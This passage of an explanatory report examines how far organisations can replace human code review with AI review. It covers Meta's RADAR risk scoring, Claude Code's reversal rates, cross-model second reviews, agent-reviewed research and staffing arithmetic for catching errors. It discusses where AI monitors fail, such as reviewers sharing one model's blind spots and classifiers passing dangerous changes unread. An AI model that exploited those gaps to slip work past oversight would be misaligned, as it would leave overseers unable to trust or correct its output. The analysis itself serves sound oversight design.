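- A rule that lets Claude approve a change doesn't start a review, so Claude may approve code that nothing has reviewed.
- If GitHub's own settings require one approval, Claude's can be enough.

A manager who knows only that "every change needs an approval" may therefore be wrong about how many changes a second person sees.

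Meta also uses a system called RADAR to sort code changes by risk. *RADAR at Meta* (2026) describes a statistical model that predicts how likely each change is to cause an incident and ranks it against other changes. Bot-written changes can merge without human review after passing fixed rules, the risk score, an AI review and a final set of automated checks. Meta at first allowed automatic approval only for changes below the 25th percentile of risk. Raising this threshold to the 50th percentile increased the system's "automation yield" to about 60%, and its safety measures stayed within their limits.

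Harjot Gill, who runs the code-review company CodeRabbit, would sort changes by how they could fail and how far the damage would spread. In an interview with Kerner, he says changes to payments, access rules or database structure, for example, should go to an engineer responsible for that area. Most of CodeRabbit's own low-risk changes go out without human review. If an engineer releases risky changes without asking for a review, a person checks that engineer's work until their record improves.

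Sorting creates a new kind of error, in which the classifier rates a dangerous change as routine. If nobody reads the changes rated routine, the organisation will learn about these mistakes only when something breaks. If people read a random sample of those changes, they would find some of the mistakes earlier.

### What a falling reversal rate can show

From June to September 2026, the number of pull requests merged into Claude Code more than doubled, while the share the team had to reverse fell by more than 40%. This is encouraging, because we would expect that share to rise if the team had cut human review too far.

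The share of changes that are faulty can fall while the number of faulty changes grows. Suppose a team merges 1,000 changes in June and reverses 50, or 5%. In September it merges 2,000 and reverses 60, or 3%. The reversal rate has fallen by 40%, but users encountered ten more faulty changes than in June.

The rate also misses many errors. The Claude Code team can fix a fault with a new change or turn off the switch that controls the faulty code, and neither may count as a reversal. Faults that nobody has noticed aren't counted either. The team published its figures in mid-October, when changes merged in September had had less time to cause trouble than those merged in June.

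Smaller changes could lower the reversal rate without any improvement in quality. If an agent splits one large change into five and one is faulty, the team reverses 20% of the changes instead of 100%. Some reversals don't involve an error, for example when a company changes its mind about a feature.

Even if quality did improve, the figures can't show that the review process caused the improvement, since the models and tests may have improved over the same months. A team could learn more by randomly assigning similar low-risk changes to be merged with or without human review, then checking both groups equally thoroughly for faults.

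Incidents are a better measure of harm, and Wang and colleagues treat the incident rate as a second limit on how far they can cut human review. But the results at the top of their post cover only volume and reversals. A team could reverse fewer changes and still have more serious incidents if the remaining faults did more damage.

### When every reviewer is the same model

The main objection in paddo's commentary is that Claude does all the AI reviewing. The agents that look for bugs, those that vote on the findings and those that check security may all miss the same problems.

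Paddo has Claude review code and then asks a model from another developer to review it again. In logs from September and October 2026, 29 of the 51 second reviews of changes that Claude had already reviewed found at least one serious bug, such as a refund counted twice after a payment service timed out. About a quarter of the second models' findings were wrong.

These figures are weaker evidence than they look, and Paddo calls them "a signal, not a benchmark". The serious bugs came from only about ten changes, and one large pull request accounted for 12 of the 29 reviews. Some of the bugs entered the code after Claude's review. Claude also decided which findings were real, so the count depends on the judgement of the model under test.

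The logs also don't show what a second review by Claude would have found, or whether the other models were stronger reviewers, as they may have been in Song's experiment. Paddo's own tests give some reason to expect that using different models helps, because Claude Opus failed the same two tests on one change in all four attempts, while Google's Gemini 4 Argon passed them every time.

People may also stop understanding the program as a whole. InfoQ's *Anthropic Says Nobody Needs a Mental Model of Claude Code* (2026) reports that nobody on the team keeps a complete picture of the code in their head. Wang and colleagues themselves say code review has two purposes, finding faults and maintaining shared understanding. Losing that understanding may not affect reversals for a long time, but it could make it harder for people to judge the risky changes that the process still sends them.

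According to InfoQ, the team's post also describes two limits of the process. An AI reviewer spent most of its effort on code that predated the change, the post says, and the team doesn't yet have one of the controls it discusses.

### Three levels of trust in research

Research is harder to organise this way because a wrong paper can't be switched off like a faulty feature. Gusev and Bernal Neira faced this problem at Purdue, where their agents produced work in weeks that would have taken months to review.

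The agents ran on one machine, using subscriptions that cost $800 a month. Within a day, one run had produced more notes than the researchers could read in a week. Every result had to pass review by a fresh agent. Each paper also went to five new agent reviewers at every stage of writing, and the cycle repeated until they found no major problem. The researchers also had models from OpenAI and Anthropic check each other's work.

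Gusev and Bernal Neira found no major scientific error in the part they checked. Before a person looked at the work, agents had found and corrected every error the researchers know of. But nobody independently reviewed the same material, so the experiment doesn't show whether people would have found those errors or others that the agents missed.

They distinguish three levels at which a result can earn trust:

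| Level | Examples | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Mechanical check | A proof checker, an automated test or a repeated computation | Can't tell whether this was the right thing to prove or compute |
| Judgement by agents | A fresh agent reviews an argument or compares a result with earlier work | May share the author's blind spots |
| Judgement by people | Experts do the same | Takes time and expertise that may not be available |

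One result can need all three checks. For a new theorem, a proof checker can confirm that the proof is valid, an agent can compare the formal statement with the claim in the paper, and an expert can decide whether the theorem matters.

Gusev and Bernal Neira count reading a machine-checked proof as learning from it, not reviewing it. They still think a field may reasonably refuse to build on some results until a person has understood them, for instance because a result could do harm or because people need to keep control of the field's direction. They want the field to state such a rule openly as a policy and give the reason for it, rather than claim that agents can't judge the work.

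### Moving a kind of result between levels

Each field would decide which level it requires for each kind of result, and demand more evidence where mistakes are costly or hard to reverse. To decide when agents can take over from people, Gusev and Bernal Neira propose an audit:

1. Experts check a random sample of the claims that agents have accepted.
2. They publish the error rate, along with the model and the date.
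3. If agents judge this kind of result no worse than people do, the field accepts their judgement for it.
4. The field repeats the audit whenever the models change, and returns the work to people if agents do worse.

Questions such as whether a result is important have no answer key, so the audit would instead compare the judgements with later events, such as whether other researchers used or replicated the result.

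This sets a fair standard, since human reviewers also miss errors. But it requires measuring people as well as agents, and detecting small differences takes many expert checks. Suppose agents and people each wrongly accept 2% of claims. To be 95% confident that agents are at most one percentage point worse, experts would have to check more than 1,000 accepted claims from each group, even if both samples had the same error rate. A small field might not finish before the next model arrived. It could allow a wider margin for results that would do little damage if wrong.

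The proposal also depends on knowing which checks each claim has passed. Gusev and Bernal Neira want agents' work to appear as a list of claims, each with its checks and whatever remains unchecked. A reader who needs only one claim could then judge it separately from the rest of the paper.

The invented organisation could do the same with its reports. It might state in a report that a program matched every figure with the customer's file, that an AI reviewer with a measured catch rate of 80% found no missing documents, and that nobody has checked the recommendation. The customer could then use the figures with some confidence and ask for a person to check the recommendation.

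### Reviewing 100,000 reports with eight people

The invented organisation's AI reviewer flags 6,500 of the 100,000 monthly reports, and 1,600 of those are wrong. It passes the other 93,500, including 400 wrong ones. People read every flagged report, plus about 800 chosen at random from all 100,000.

Reading these 7,300 reports at ten minutes each takes about 1,200 hours, or eight full-time staff. Reading every report would take 111 staff. If each of the 800 sampled reports took half an hour to label reliably, the organisation would need about ten staff instead of eight.

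The random sample is meant to measure the error rate and reveal changes in it, and it corrects few errors directly. Roughly 750 of the 800 reports would be ones that the AI reviewer had passed, and only about three of those would be wrong. If an update halved the AI reviewer's catch rate to 40%, a sample of the same size would contain about ten wrong reports that the reviewer had passed. One month's count could still be misleading, but several months of higher counts would be a clear warning.

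Most of the benefit depends on how many of the wrong reports people catch among those flagged. If they catch half of the 1,600, 800 get through. With the 400 that the AI reviewer missed, that makes about 1,200 wrong reports, so the error rate falls only from 2% to 1.2%. If people catch 90%, only 160 flagged errors get through, and the total falls to about 560.

In general, if the AI reviewer flags a share *c* of the wrong reports and people catch a share *h* of those, then

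wrong reports remaining = 2,000 × (1 − *c* × *h*)

| AI reviewer's catch rate | People catch 50% of flagged errors | People catch 90% of flagged errors |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 1,400 | 920 |
| 80% | 1,200 | 560 |
| 95% | 1,050 | 290 |
| 100% | 1,000 | 200 |

An AI reviewer that flagged every wrong report would still leave 1,000 of them uncaught if people caught half of the flagged errors. Keeping the existing reviewer and getting people to catch 90% of the errors it flags would leave 560. So this organisation should improve its human review before it pays for a better AI reviewer.

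The formula multiplies the two rates, so the result can't exceed the lower one. Once people catch 90%, the AI reviewer's 80% is the lower rate, and raising it by a point removes slightly more errors than raising the human rate by a point.

A human catch rate of 50% is realistic, since reviewers in most of the trials with planted errors caught fewer than half. Those trials don't show how to reach 90%, but the organisation can afford to try. It could double the time for each flagged report to twenty minutes, which would raise the total to about 15 staff. It could also have the AI reviewer mark the passage that led it to flag the report, and plant known errors to give people feedback on what they miss and measure whether these changes raise the catch rate.

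### Choosing the next report to read

If staff have time left over, they should read next where they can prevent the most harm. For any report, the expected benefit of a reading is roughly

chance that the report is wrong × chance that the reader notices × harm if it goes out

Dividing this by the reading time gives the benefit per minute. If readers are equally good with all files and every error does the same harm, only the first term matters. About one in four flagged reports is wrong, compared with one in 20 of the 4,000 reports on tangled files that the AI reviewer passed and about one in 450 of the other 89,500 passed reports. People should therefore read the flagged reports first, then the passed reports on tangled files.

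Differences in harm can change which reports people should read first. If a typical error costs $500, an unread flagged report carries an expected loss of about $125. Suppose the AI reviewer passed a few reports that lead to payments where an error would cost $100,000. Even if only one in 450 of them is wrong, each carries an expected loss of about $220, so people should read them before the flagged reports. The Claude Code team similarly always requires a person to review changes to billing.

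### How common release without human review is

Surveys give very different answers, largely because they ask different questions. VentureBeat, a technology news site, surveyed its readers and panel members in July and August 2026. *The share of enterprises trusting AI agents to make production changes* (Plumb, 2026) reports that the share trusting agents to change live systems on automated checks alone fell from 75% to 56%.

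Those figures include plans as well as current practice. Among August respondents whose organisations deploy autonomous agents, 32% already allowed some low-risk changes without human review, and another 24% were working towards doing so within a year. The share expecting to keep human approval for the foreseeable future rose from 20% in July to 42% in August.

Only 140 people responded in August, including some whose organisations had no autonomous agents. They chose to take part, and they were different people from the July group. More of the August group had the final say over buying AI, but the share also fell among those buyers, from 88% to 61%. The change in respondents therefore doesn't seem to explain the whole drop, though it's unclear how far the result applies to other companies.

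Of respondents whose organisations test AI systems before release, 61% reported at least one case in the previous year in which a system passed the tests and then failed in front of customers. The 61% is not an error rate, because an organisation with one failure in 1,000 releases counts the same as one with ten failures in 20.

Human review looks much more common in the LeadDev survey of engineers and their managers, which CodeRabbit sponsored. Kerner reports that 82% of respondents said developers still manually review most or all AI-generated code before merging it. In the same survey, 47% said their organisations rely on AI agents to review code that those agents wrote, so many organisations evidently do both.

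The 82% figure measures only how often people look at code. When asked how well they understand it, 58% said they understand the intent but not every detail, and 11% said they mostly check that the code runs and passes its tests. Respondents may also overstate how much they review. Most merged pull requests in Amplifying's GitHub sample had no recorded human reviewer, although public projects may work differently from companies.

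In October 2026, Google DeepMind reported that about 88% of changes to its own code still needed a person to steer the work or contribute to it, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026). This figure measures how much agents can do alone. It doesn't show that people reviewed 88% of changes or that 12% went out unread, because a person who steers an agent may never read the finished code, and a change that an agent made alone may still go to a reviewer.

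Few organisations seem to collect the information they need to decide how much human review they can safely give up. In the LeadDev survey, 30% of respondents said their organisations track how much AI processing they use, but only 22% said they track defects that reach the live product. Without that count, a team that stops reading some of its changes can't tell whether more errors are getting through.
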